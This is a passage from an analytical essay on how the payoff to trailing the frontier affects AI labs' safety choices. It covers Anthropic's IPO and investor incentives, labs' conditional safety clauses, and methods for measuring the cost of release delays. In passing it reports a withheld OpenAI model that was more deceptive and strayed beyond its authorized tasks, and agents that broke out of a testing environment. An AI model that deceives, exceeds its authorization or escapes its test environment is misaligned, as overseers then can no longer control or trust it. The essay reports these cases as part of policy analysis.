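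Some of the agreements require Anthropic to pay for computing power even if it doesn't use it. Losing customers would therefore be costly, but pausing the training of new models might not be, because the company could use the same chips to serve customers who are already waiting.

Anthropic's owners also have a great deal to lose. In the November offering, existing shareholders sold only about 24 million shares, worth $2 billion, in a company valued at $1.5 trillion. Most of the wealth that founders and staff hold in the company would therefore disappear if the company did, at least until they sell more. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic continues to build that technology, so the owners' large stake has not stopped it, though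 it might have moved faster if they had less to lose.

Published safety policies show that labs pay attention to their rivals. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's 2025 framework both allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same level of danger without them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's 2026 filing to mean that the company will let outside evaluators in but will slow frontier model development only if the whole industry does.

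These clauses are evidence of competitive pressure, but they don't show how that pressure varies with the size of the second prize. A lab would want such a clause whether it stood to lose a tenth of its business or all of it. The clauses also show only what labs permit themselves to do, not what they have done.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 suggests the opposite. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI may have been able to wait because its income was secure.

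But OpenAI may have had other reasons to withhold the model. Its agents had broken out of a testing environment two months earlier, so another failure would have been especially damaging. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only a few weeks, so the company still had a new product to offer, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It was also preparing to go public in 2027 and was about to sign the White House accord on safety. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have released the model if second place had paid less.

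The wider trend is no easier to interpret. Revenue, the danger of the models and public scrutiny all rose during 2026, so a lab that became more careful may have been responding to any of them. Outsiders also hear about withheld models much more often than about skipped tests.

The source of a developer's income may matter as much for safety as the amount. CNAS argues that businesses and governments tend to demand more safety than consumers do, because they lose more from a failure and can examine what they buy. OpenAI's recent growth has come mainly from businesses, which is somewhat encouraging. But when a lab uses its best model internally to build the next one, it has no customer to satisfy. If recursive self-improvement is the real prize, buyers may have the least influence over the most dangerous work.

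### Measuring the payoff to being months behind

Measuring how the payoff falls as a developer trails further behind the frontier would require each developer's quarterly profit from its models and the number of months its best model lagged. The profit figures would have to count sales through cloud companies the same way for every developer, and large companies such as Google would have to report AI separately. It would also help to separate customers who can switch easily from those who can't, and to record each lab's spare computing power.

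Even then, a simple comparison could mislead, because a rich developer can afford to stay close to the frontier. High profits and short lags would go together even if customers didn't care about the lag. The best evidence would come from delays unrelated to demand. For example, a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that happens, its sales over the following year would help show how much revenue a longer lag costs.

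A researcher could also test this by comparing Anthropic's share price before and after each major release by a rival. If the winner takes everything, as in the first valuation example above, news that lowers Anthropic's chance of coming first by 10 percentage points should cut its value by $275 billion, or 18 percent. With a prize spread of $500 billion, the same news should cut it by $50 billion, or 3 percent.

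One release would not be enough, because the price also moves a lot for other reasons. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion around noon on its first day of trading and about $1.75 trillion at the close. A rival's good model can also raise investors' hopes for the whole industry, which would hide part of the loss.

With enough releases, though, the results would help replace Gan's assumptions about the size of the prize and how decisive a head start is. They would also show how much money a lab loses by delaying a release. If a lab earns $20 billion a year when it is level with the leader and $18 billion when it is a month behind, a year spent a month behind costs it $2 billion. If it can catch up within three months, an extra month of safety testing costs it at most about $500 million.
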